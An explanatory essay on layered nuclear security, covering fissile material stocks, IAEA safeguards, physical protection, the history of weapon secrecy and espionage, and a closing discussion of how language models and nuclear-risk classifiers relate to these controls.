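# Nuclear security as a layered system of material control, physical protection and detection, and its lessons for AI

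## Nuclear material and the layers that guard it

Nuclear terrorism is the use, or threatened use, of a nuclear explosive or radioactive material by a group that is not a government. No such group has ever set off a nuclear explosive. Governments and international bodies try to prevent one from doing so through several systems that developed separately: inspectors who check that nuclear material is where its owners say it is, guards and fences around the buildings that hold it, programmes that remove material from weakly guarded sites, radiation detectors at borders, police and intelligence services, and emergency teams in case the other systems fail. Together, these systems are usually called layered defence. This approach interests people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety because they face a similar choice between limiting who can get a dangerous capability and preparing for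 those who get it anyway.

### Highly enriched uranium and plutonium

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, meaning material that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and almost none occurs naturally in usable form. Uranium has several isotopes, versions of the element with different numbers of neutrons. The *Safeguards Glossary* of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, puts the fissile isotope, uranium-235, at about 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so plants must separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually in long chains of centrifuges. The IAEA classifies uranium with at least 20 percent uranium-235 as highly enriched uranium (HEU) and treats it as material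 that could go into a weapon without further enrichment.

Plutonium occurs in nature only in trace amounts. Reactors produce it when a uranium-238 nucleus absorbs a neutron and, after two radioactive decays, becomes plutonium-239, which is fissile. The plutonium stays in the intensely radioactive spent fuel until a reprocessing plant separates it chemically.

Both routes require an industrial plant. According to *Fissile material stocks*, by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of experts, fourteen countries run enrichment plants and five run civilian reprocessing plants. In *Preventing a Nuclear 9/11*, an essay from George W. Bush's presidency, Matthew Bunn thought it extremely unlikely that a terrorist group could make either material in the foreseeable future. He inferred that terrorists cannot build a bomb if states protect the stocks they have made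 from theft and transfer, and most of the field rests on this inference. It carries so much weight because Bunn was far less confident that the later steps would stop terrorists. He reported that repeated government studies had concluded that a sophisticated group with enough material might well manage a crude device.

The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), a study the US Congress ordered, names three ways a group could get around states' nuclear monopoly: a state helps it, a state's controls fail, or a state collapses. Bunn considered deliberate help improbable because retaliation could destroy the regime that gave it, which leaves theft as the main worry.

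The IAEA's planning figure is the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is contained in 125 kilograms of uranium at 20 percent enrichment or about 28 kilograms at 90 percent. The figures allow for processing losses, and the IAEA warns in its glossary against confusing them with critical masses (a critical mass is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction). Writers also often treat them as the minimum needed for a bomb, an interpretation Moore (2025) rejects in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. He notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. He estimates that if the IAEA did the same, its inspectors would have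 to visit about twice as often. The agency is already short of money, so budgets and politics help keep the figure where it is.

### World stocks

IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) gives the most recent world totals, as of the beginning of 2025. HEU here means only highly enriched uranium that has not been inside a working reactor.

| Tonnes | Total | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons | Under IAEA or Euratom safeguards |
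|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | 1,240 | 1,100 | 140 | about 8 |
| Separated plutonium | 570 | 140 | 430 | about 150 |

The plutonium alone amounts to roughly 71,000 significant quantities of 8 kilograms each. The columns do not fully separate military from civilian material. The 140 tonnes of HEU "not available" for weapons include fuel that navies hold in reserve for their reactors, and the 430 tonnes of plutonium include American surplus, most of which is still in the form of weapon components. Governments declared a smaller amount of plutonium, about 379 tonnes, as civilian at the end of 2024, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026).

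The military figures are imprecise because only the United States and the United Kingdom have published official data on their weapon material. For other countries, the panel relies largely on outside estimates that often carry large uncertainties. An error of 1 percent in the HEU total would be more than 12 tonnes, which at weapon-grade enrichment is several hundred significant quantities, so no one could use these totals to detect a theft.

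As the last column shows, inspectors from the IAEA or from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear authority, cover less than a tenth of the world's weapon-usable material, so international inspection does not protect the rest from theft. A further 15 tonnes of Russian plutonium fall under a 1997 monitoring agreement with the United States, though IPFM doubts that any inspections now take place.

### Inspectors and guards face different adversaries

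Safeguards and security are different, though people often treat them as one thing. Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and monitoring that the IAEA uses to try to detect a state diverting its own nuclear material to weapons. Physical protection is the guards, barriers, alarms and procedures that stop other people from stealing the material or sabotaging the plant.

Inspectors and guards have to expect different tricks. The concealment methods in the IAEA glossary include falsified records, dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, material borrowed from another facility for the days of an inspection, and obstacles put in the inspectors' way. These methods suit an operator who controls the building and has a government's backing, but they are of little use to a burglar. Inspectors succeed if they notice a diversion early enough for other governments to react, but they cannot stop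 material from leaving the site. Guards have to stop it, or at least delay it until help arrives. Bunn suggested that guards anywhere in the world should be able to defeat two small groups of well-armed and well-trained outsiders, one or two well-placed insiders, or the outsiders and insiders working together. An insider is a person with authorised access who steals material or helps others to steal it.

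Either system, safeguards or security, can fail while the other holds. The IAEA (2026) warned in a report on Iran that the longer it could not verify the country's declared inventories, the greater the risk that it could not provide assurance against diversion. That is a failure of safeguards, and it doesn't show whether Iranian guards would stop a thief. The American weapons stockpile, by contrast, is heavily guarded but has no international inspection. Good material accounting serves both systems because it can reveal theft as well as diversion by a government, though only after the material has gone.

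Officials were slow to worry about the theft of nuclear material. When J. Robert Oppenheimer told a congressional hearing in 1946 that someone could smuggle the components of a bomb into New York, officials had Soviet agents in mind. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) dates the change to 1967, when a report to the US Atomic Energy Commission raised the possibility that terrorists might acquire plutonium or HEU and make a crude bomb. The commission then wrote its first rules requiring private owners of nuclear material to secure it.

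### A plot from acquisition to delivery

A group might plan to steal HEU from a research reactor, move it across a border, build a device and take it to a city. *Nuclear Terrorism* (Medalia, 2005), a briefing for the US Congress, divides such a plot into acquisition and delivery. Dividing it into four stages (acquisition, transport, construction and delivery) makes it easier to see where each layer acts.

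The earliest layer is removing nuclear material from a site before a plot to steal it begins. Bunn argued that this is the only way to guarantee that no one will steal it from that site. In one small example, Switzerland shipped about 20 kilograms of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities, to the Savannah River Site in South Carolina in 2016. The contractor there has since finished mixing it with substances that make it hard to extract again, according to IPFM's blog (2026). Sweden, Belgium, Italy, Germany and Japan have also sent plutonium there.

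If the material is still at the reactor, the thieves have to get past its physical protection. Safeguards help only indirectly against theft, since inspectors may later find that the stock does not match the records. Safeguards matter more when a government supplies the material on purpose.

Once nuclear material leaves a facility, Bunn wrote, the difficulty of finding it multiplies "a thousand-fold". The number is rhetorical, but the material is hard to find because the quantity is small, the radiation is weak and the routes are many. Finding and seizing material after it has left authorised control is called interdiction. Medalia distinguishes official border crossings from the open stretches between them. At a crossing, officers and detectors have to find one bad load in an enormous flow of legal traffic. Between crossings, anyone a patrol sees entering is already breaking the law, but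 there are thousands of miles to watch. He also compares the plotters with drug smugglers, who expect to lose some shipments and treat the loss as a business cost. A group with a single load cannot do that, so a substantial chance of detection might deter it, although it would also take far more care over the crossing.

Police and intelligence services can act at any stage, but their best opportunity comes while the group is building the weapon. The group has to recruit people with technical skills, find premises and keep the project going for weeks, months or years. The political scientist Jacob Shapiro describes a dilemma that the National Academies apply to this case. Terrorist leaders need messages and meetings to control their operatives, but each one gives the authorities another chance to notice the group. The IAEA's conversion times suggest a minimum for how long the work takes. The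 agency assumes that a state with every facility built and every process rehearsed would need seven to ten days to turn HEU or plutonium metal into finished weapon components, and one to three weeks if it started from compounds such as oxides. A clandestine group would presumably take longer.

The group may have to cross a border again to deliver the device, because the stages have no fixed order and it might have built the device abroad. After that, the defenders have few ways left to stop the attack. Bunn saw almost no chance of finding a bomb within 48 hours if the authorities knew only which city it was in. Emergency response includes trying to disable a device once it is found, and evacuation, medical care and clean-up if it goes off. Investigators would then try to trace the material to its source, and that prospect gives governments another reason to guard their stocks and refuse to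 help terrorists.

Medalia writes that many layers give a better chance of stopping a plot than one or two. This is true as long as the layers fail for different reasons. Bribery may get material out of the vault and also through the border gate, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

### Explosives and dirty bombs

Unlike the stolen or improvised nuclear explosives discussed so far, two other kinds of device involve no chain reaction. A radiological dispersal device, or dirty bomb, scatters radioactive material, and a radiological exposure device is a hidden source that irradiates people who pass by. Bunn cites an estimate of 500,000 deaths from a nuclear bomb equivalent to 10,000 tons of TNT at Grand Central Station in New York on a working day. He expected a dirty bomb to cause few deaths, if any, but to force the evacuation of many city blocks and possibly cause tens of billions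 of dollars in disruption and cleanup costs. The National Academies consider the dirty bomb the more likely weapon because hospitals and industry everywhere use suitable radioactive sources.

The two sorts of material also differ in how easily they can be detected. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, compared with 5.3 years for cobalt-60, a common industrial source. Medalia puts the radioactivity of uranium-235 at roughly one hundred-millionth that of material suited to a dirty bomb. A detector that reliably finds stray industrial sources may therefore perform badly at finding HEU.

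Incident statistics blur the distinction. The IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database held 4,626 reports for the years 1993 to 2025, and Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) explains that they cover nuclear material, other radioactive isotopes and contaminated goods together. The agency sorts them by intent. As Nuclear Engineering International reports, 359 were, or were likely to be, connected with trafficking or malicious use, and 3,147 probably were not. For the other 1,120 the reporting state had supplied too little information to decide, in the words of the IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)*|

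The figure of 359 is therefore neither a count of stolen bomb material nor an upper limit on trafficking. When Bunn wrote, the IAEA had confirmed 18 thefts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### Evidence about an attack that has not happened

The absence of a nuclear attack is the most obvious evidence about the layers, but it settles very little because it is consistent with two different explanations. The National Academies wrote in 2024 that it was "no accident" that the world had been spared a nuclear attack, and credited deterrence, arms control and nonproliferation. Mueller (2008), in *The Atomic Terrorist*, argues instead that the task is very difficult. A group would have to clear a long series of barriers, from getting the highly enriched uranium to keeping the secret for years, and Mueller considers its chance of clearing them all vanishingly small.

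Two groups stand out in the public record for having sought a nuclear weapon, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. If we treat them as two independent attempts with the same chance of success, *p*, the probability that both fail is (1 − *p*)², which stays above 5 percent until *p* reaches about 78 percent. By the usual statistical standard, two failures are therefore compatible with a defence that would stop only one attempt in four, and also with one that would stop almost all of them. A longer list of failures would not identify the layer responsible either, since a group may give up for lack of skill, money or interest before it meets any guards.

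The National Academies came to a similar view in their 2023 study. They found little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear terrorism, and they pointed out that adversaries adapt, so a rate measured on one route may no longer hold once smugglers move to another. They saw more promise in narrower questions, such as how likely a particular detector at a car crossing is to register a given level of radiation.

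Most of the useful evidence answers narrow questions. Inspections can establish, within measurement error, whether a plant's records match its stock. Mock attacks test guards, usually with some warning, against the kinds of attackers the planners imagined. Detector trials measure the alarm rate for known sources in known conditions. Seizure records prove that thefts occurred and sometimes show who caught the thieves, but they include only the cases that were discovered. Any estimate of the undiscovered cases depends on assumptions about how they resemble the discovered ones. Mathematical models can combine such numbers into a probability for a whole plot, but they depend on expert judgement for inputs that nobody has measured. The National Academies advise analysts to examine the experts' biases along with their answers.

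## Why control rests on material rather than on secret weapon designs

The idea that governments can prevent a bomb by controlling its material is older than the fear of nuclear terrorism. In January 1946, the US State Department asked five consultants how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and its physicist was Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime Los Alamos laboratory that designed the first bombs. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official to whom the group answered. It concluded that control should focus on uranium and a few dangerous activities, because the underlying knowledge would spread whatever governments did.

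### The argument of 1946

The consultants began with the fact that uranium is the only substance found in significant quantities in nature that can maintain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield bomb material, but only with a fairly large amount of uranium. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, they wrote, control would be vastly more difficult. Because it required uranium, anyone who controlled uranium controlled every route to a bomb.

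The consultants saw no comparable way to control knowledge. Competent scientists everywhere already knew the main findings, and a bomb required the same industry that countries were building to raise their living standards. The consultants thought any effort to bar inquiry was "doomed to failure". They estimated that a rival who learned America's theoretical secrets could skip dead ends and work on several steps at once, which might save a year or so, or no significant time at all. The rival would still need a large programme lasting many years.

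The Acheson-Lilienthal Report classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of three problems: getting the raw material, turning it into enough fissile material of the right quality, or making a weapon from it. It therefore listed uranium mining and refining, enrichment, the reactors and separation plants that produce plutonium, and research on atomic explosives. The last item shows that the report did not treat weapon knowledge as harmless. It proposed giving a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, a monopoly on all four activities, and it would have let the United States withhold information about building the bomb until the final stage of the handover.

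The monopoly was meant to solve a problem with inspection. If countries ran their own plants and only promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to judge what each plant was for. The consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant of the type then in use would need 300 inspectors. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a warning, whatever its owner said about it.

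The Soviet Union rejected the version of the plan that the United States took to the United Nations in June 1946, and countries kept their own plants. The IAEA's later safeguards mostly follow the arrangement that the consultants considered inadequate, in which countries own the plants and international inspectors check them. But the safeguards do concentrate on material, as the consultants did.

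### What the spies saved

The Soviet bomb is a good test of what a stolen design is worth, because Soviet spies obtained one. The Soviet Union had several spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, while Germany and Japan had none, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a US Department of Energy history. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, passed on detailed information about the weapon's design. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, supplied less but confirmed what Fuchs had sent, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also sent material. None of the three knew about the others. Most of the spies volunteered out of political conviction, and OSTI considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept them all out.

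In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that Fuchs told the physicists in Moscow about properties of plutonium that they could not measure because they had no samples. Fuchs also gave them a rather detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of it, though probably not an exact one.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet programme are fairly close. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said in 1950 that Fuchs had speeded up the Soviet work by one to two years, according to a newspaper report headlined *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. OSTI gives at least 12 to 18 months for Soviet espionage as a whole. A summary of Holloway's book by the Carnegie Corporation (1995) gives "months or even years". All of these are judgements about how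 long a Soviet programme without spies would have taken, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between measurements would be.

A speaker in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* goes further, claiming that the Soviets needed only a fraction of the time, money and manpower that the Americans did. The dates do not support the claim about time. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, and the Soviets tested their first bomb four years later, on 29 August 1949. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal creation to its first test. Because the Soviet Union was also recovering from a devastating war, the comparison cannot show that the stolen design was of little use. It does show that most of the work remained after the Soviets had the design.

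Much of that work was getting the material. In August 1945 the Soviet leaders did not know where they would find enough uranium. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the project in 1951, and by Holloway's account about half of them were prospecting for uranium or mining it. Soviet scientists searching occupied Germany had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide. Yulii Khariton, who led the bomb's design, told Holloway that this find had saved a year on the first experimental reactor, which is close to the lower estimates of the time saved by all the spying. Later the engineers had to shut down their first plutonium production reactor for a year, and they made no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

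American forecasters had expected the Soviet bomb later than it came. An October 1946 intelligence estimate, described in a CIA history of the agency's early forecasts, put it between 1950 and 1953. Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate who had run one of the Manhattan Project's main laboratories, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if it took until 1970, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. Yet the Soviet programme was behind its own schedule, since its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, had first promised a bomb for 1947. The American surprise is therefore weak evidence for the value of espionage. Part of the error was about uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium, but Soviet prospectors eventually found all they needed. The consultants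 had also believed that rich deposits were confined to a few special geological settings. They were right about the physics but overestimated how scarce rich ore was, which is one reason why controls today concentrate more on enriched uranium and plutonium than on ore.

Two smaller episodes show how unpredictable the effects of secrecy can be. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a secret British report concluding that a bomb was possible. Nobody acted on it for about a year, because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Meanwhile a young Soviet physicist, Georgii Flerov, noticed that British and American scientists had suddenly stopped publishing on fission. Their silence alerted him, and in April 1942 he wrote to warn Stalin.

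### The Nth Country Experiment

The Soviet Union had first-rate physicists and a stolen bomb design. In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to test whether a country needed a stolen design to build a bomb. Analysts called whichever state might get the bomb next the "Nth country". The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government papers declassified, has published what the government will release about the experiment.

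The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory chose two new PhDs in physics, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a weapon that would give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use any unclassified literature and help, including computer time, but had to avoid classified information. They communicated with their supervising committee only in writing, so that committee members couldn't give them hints through their reactions. Their own work was still secret, and the laboratory gave them security clearances, because the law classifies most information about nuclear explosives regardless of who develops it.

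The experiment was supposed to last a year but took about three. Dobson and Selden had a final draft by December 1966, after roughly three person-years of work, and held an imaginary test of their bomb in April 1967. They learned whether the design would have worked only after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson remembered being told that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. They had chosen the harder of the two types of bomb that the United States built in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and said they could have finished the other much sooner. Two reviewers remarked that a government in a hurry might not choose the more interesting problem, as a scientist would.

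This is strong evidence that official secrecy could not keep a basic design from capable people, but these physicists were unusually capable. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had twenty years of published research and knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Los Alamos scientists had not known. Their report lists possible security leaks they came across, but censors have removed the details.

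The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Weekly Document 8 Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), is more sceptical about what such a team could achieve. He calls this a hunch and allows that a team of three senior physicists with relevant experience might have achieved more. He also points out that Dobson and Selden never built anything, and that designing a bomb is a small job compared with producing the fissile material and assembling a device without dying in the process. The Livermore report's own cost estimate supports him. Two or three people had done the design, but the facilities for making the plutonium were estimated to cost $60 million in the money of the time, plus about $10 million a year to run, and to need a staff of several hundred.

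In 1976 a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, repeated a version of the exercise by designing a bomb on paper from public sources. He said he wanted to show that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, as the consultants had argued.

### Skills that documents do not carry

Neither Phillips nor the Livermore physicists had to build anything in a workshop. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi treat that practical work as central in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can (definitions from Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb*). Drawing on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections, they argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to making a nuclear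 weapon. If the designers stopped work and trained no successors, the weapons would be, in a qualified sense, "uninvented", because a later generation would have to do something closer to inventing them again than to copying them.

In a short version for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. But the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* includes among the things a would-be nuclear state needs an institution capable of managing a large construction project, which spying cannot provide. Frank, at Livermore, similarly said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on understanding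 was much harder.

The Soviet programme fits the theory only up to a point. It still needed four years to build a bomb after it had a detailed description of a working one, but Holloway traces the main delays to uranium, reactors and enrichment. The scarcest skills may well have been those for making material, and a shortage of skill in running reactors is hard to separate from a shortage of material.

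The argument is also about states that want dependable weapons. A terrorist group might settle for one crude device and a high risk of failure, and the government studies that Bunn cited suggest that a sophisticated group could build one. Selden reached a similar view decades after the experiment, but said the group would have to be "really technically savvy" and have a lot of resources. The need for tacit knowledge probably stops some groups, but governments did not create that obstacle and can do little to strengthen it beyond keeping their own weapon designers from selling their services.

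### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

Congress put more faith in secrecy than the consultants had. In the same year as their report, it passed the first Atomic Energy Act, which created a category of information called "restricted data". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that under the present Act, which dates from 1954, restricted data about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, whereas ordinary information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. The rule covers even a student who works the data out alone from library books. It is a crime to communicate restricted data with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States, and the Attorney General can ask a court to stop a person who is about to do so.

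In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a writer, had interviewed scientists and officials and pieced the account together. The government conceded that the science was in the public domain, but argued that the danger lay in setting out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". The judge was uneasy but granted a preliminary injunction that blocked publication.

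That September, the *Madison Press Connection*, a small Wisconsin newspaper, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. Because the information was now public, the government dropped the suit, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in its November issue. No higher court ever ruled on the injunction, so the constitutional question is still open.

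An injunction can silence a writer the government knows about, but not everyone else who might make the same inferences, and the lawsuit had made it public that there was something worth inferring. The damage in this case was probably limited because the weapon was a hydrogen bomb. Dobson and Selden had been confident that their own design would work untested, but they had seen no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing it, and a test requires a country's resources.

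### The Khan network and the spread of centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan's network sold something closer to working drawings than the explanation Morland published. Khan, a metallurgist, had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network of suppliers provided enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. When Libya gave up its weapons programme in December 2003, it handed over documents it had obtained from the network, which described a warhead of Chinese origin. Investigators later found computer files of more compact designs held by Swiss members of the network. They could destroy those files, but they could not know how many copies other people had.

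Libya's drawings had not brought it close to a bomb, because it had never produced any highly enriched uranium. This is consistent with the 1946 argument, though it is a single case and Libya's engineers may not have been able to use the drawings anyway. The network's centrifuges were more dangerous than its drawings, since a buyer who mastered them could make highly enriched uranium.

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), R. Scott Kemp, a physicist and former State Department adviser, examined the history of centrifuge development in about twenty countries. He concluded that many states could build the early, simple types, even without much foreign help. He argues that export controls can slow a determined state but cannot stop it, so prevention depends mostly on whether governments want the bomb.

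Kemp's argument challenges the consultants' strongest point. They had toured the wartime enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which were enormous and used huge amounts of power. They wrote that enrichment plants would quite probably always be like this, but that it was "not a law of nature". They were right to be cautious, because centrifuges later made it possible to enrich uranium in a modest plant. Controlling material now depends partly on controlling the knowledge of how to build centrifuges, which spreads as other knowledge does.

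The case for controlling material is weaker for states than it looked in 1946. A government with uranium and enough time can make its own weapons-usable material, so outsiders have to rely on detecting the effort and persuading it to stop. The case remains much stronger for terrorists. A hidden group would struggle to supply and run even a small centrifuge plant, so the main worry is still theft, which guards can help prevent.

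### What secrecy still adds

Secrecy has had some value. It kept Germany and Japan out of the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union did obtain secrets, but if the estimates are right, it would have needed another year or two without them. The US Energy Department still redacts most of the Livermore report, and the National Security Archive, which works to get such documents released, finds it hard to fault the principle. The department has disclosed that the experiment succeeded but withholds the list of publications that the physicists used, so a reader today would have to repeat their search.

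Secrecy matters less than control of material, as simple arithmetic shows. If a group obtains enough material with probability *m* and, once it has the material, builds a working device with probability *b*, the chance that it does both is *m* × *b*. For illustration, let *m* be 1 in 1,000 and *b* be 1 in 4. Perfect instructions could raise *b* to 1 at most, which would make the risk four times as large, and states could cancel that increase by making theft a quarter as likely. If the guards failed completely, *m* could rise a thousandfold. This calculation leaves out that secrecy may discourage groups from trying at all. Perfect instructions might tempt more groups to try, and the total risk would then rise more than fourfold.

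Plant layouts, transport schedules and alarm settings are another kind of secret, and they affect *m* directly because they help a thief get the material. These secrets are easier to keep than physics because they are local and can be changed. For example, a plant that learns its delivery schedule has leaked can move the delivery.

### Language models and nuclear knowledge

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could affect both kinds of secret. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced that it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier for conversations about nuclear subjects. The program separates worrying conversations from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. Anthropic reported that it sorted about 96 percent of conversations correctly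 in preliminary tests. That figure does not measure whether the answers it would block could help anyone build a bomb, which is much harder to test.

Companies have a practical reason to involve the government, because much of what they would need to write a realistic test is classified. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* describes this as a significant barrier. The Forum, an industry body of AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security experts in 2025 and chose to concentrate on theft and sabotage, partly because outsiders can discuss those without secret weapon data. The experts said that a malicious group's main bottleneck is high-quality nuclear material, and the Forum suggested that strengthening plant security might be more useful than concentrating on what the models can do. This conclusion favors companies that sell models, but it agrees with the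 older evidence.

Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, reach similar conclusions and are more specific about where a model might help an attacker. Their work came out of the same workshops, with money from the Forum, so it is not independent support. Regulators, courts and planning authorities publish more about nuclear plants than most people can analyse unaided. A model could combine these documents to identify a weakly protected site or suggest what lies behind a redaction. Nobody at the workshops measured the effect, but participants generally expected models to help more with choosing a target and planning the attack than with carrying it out. Some doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also search large quantities of data.

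The worry resembles the government's argument against *The Progressive*, that harmless facts can become dangerous when combined. Zhang and Henderson think restricted-data law could apply directly to AI. A chatbot that produced bomb instructions might be communicating restricted data even if it had worked them out from public sources. A company can filter the output of a model it runs on its own computers. If it publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system, anyone can run an unfiltered copy, and the company cannot recall it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that such weights might themselves count as secret from the moment of training. They would like clear federal thresholds, but they wonder whether restricting information is the right tool once ordinary people can use a model to reconstruct it.

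How much an AI model could weaken nuclear security depends on what people can learn from it. Better advice on weapon design would make stolen material more dangerous, and guards would have to assume that any thief could use it, but the system would still work if they stopped the theft. Better advice on getting past the guards would weaken control of the material, on which the rest of the system depends. Better advice on building centrifuges would also weaken that control, by helping states enrich their own uranium. Plants can respond to the risk of theft by publishing less about their security and by testing their defences against attackers who have planned with a model's help. Those measures would not stop a state from building centrifuges, so governments have to rely on detecting the work.

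## What safeguards inspections can and cannot detect

The IAEA's inspectors are partly responsible for detecting secret enrichment programmes, but for decades they mainly checked the material and plants that governments had declared. These checks work well where the material comes in countable pieces, but much less well in plants where it moves through pipes as a liquid or gas.

### The treaty and the agreements under it

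The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Article III.1 obliges all other members to accept IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Some observers stress that the IAEA has a mandate to verify only these safeguards agreements, and not the treaty itself. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* rejects the distinction, since a state that breaks its safeguards agreement also breaks Article III. (NPEC is the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a Washington research group.)

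Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under the agreement, the state must keep a national accounting system, report its stocks and any changes in them, describe the design of its plants and let inspectors check all of this. States can also accept an Additional Protocol, which the IAEA drew up in 1997. It gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material.

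The protocol affects how much the IAEA will conclude. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the agency found in the early 2020s that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities in 72 countries. In another 60, it was still looking into possible undeclared material. For 45 countries that had a comprehensive agreement but no protocol, it concluded only that the declared material had remained in peaceful activities.

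The five nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer for inspection and can later withdraw material from safeguards, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* explains. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accept safeguards only on particular items. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. Inspectors therefore have the least access in the countries that hold almost all the world's weapon-usable material.

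### How an inspection works

Inspectors need to understand a building before they can check what is in it. The operator describes the design, and inspectors visit to see whether the description is accurate and where material could leave unrecorded. Governments originally had to send the design about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. They must now send it as soon as they decide to build.

The IAEA and the operator divide the plant into material balance areas, which are zones with their own accounts, and agree on where to measure what goes in and out. The operator keeps the accounts, and the government reports the changes. At least once a year the operator lists everything present, and inspectors compare the list with the stock. They count items, read serial numbers, weigh containers, check the contents with radiation detectors and send small samples to a laboratory.

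Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose containers at random. Suppose a store holds 100 canisters with 1 kilogram of plutonium in each, and the operator has emptied eight to get one significant quantity. If inspectors measure 30 canisters, the chance that they miss all eight is about 5 percent. The operator would do better to take 80 grams from every canister, because inspectors would then need instruments precise enough to detect that a canister was 8 percent short.

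Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container and cameras record movements in key rooms. Together they preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, so inspectors don't have to remeasure the whole stock each time. Inspectors also wipe surfaces with cloths, because a few microscopic particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium further than its owner admits.

The IAEA bases the frequency of these checks on its timeliness goals. NPEC's *Unsafeguardable* defines detection time as the longest period that may pass between a diversion and its discovery. The goal is one month for a significant quantity of separated plutonium or unirradiated HEU, three months if the material is in irradiated fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. The one-month goal is longer than the IAEA's own estimates of the time a fully prepared state would need to convert the material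 into weapon components, so such a state could finish them before an inspection exposed the diversion.

### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors can count fuel rods, but they cannot count plutonium dissolved in acid. For a plant that handles material in bulk, they rely on a sum:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

A plant that began the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 8,000, shipped 7,950 and ended with 140 would have 10 kilograms unaccounted for. That is more than a significant quantity, but the explanation would probably be innocent. Plutonium sticks to equipment or leaves in waste, and every measurement has some error, so the amount unaccounted for is almost never zero and is sometimes negative. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kilograms of plutonium had built up inside the equipment of a Japanese fuel plant at Tokai.

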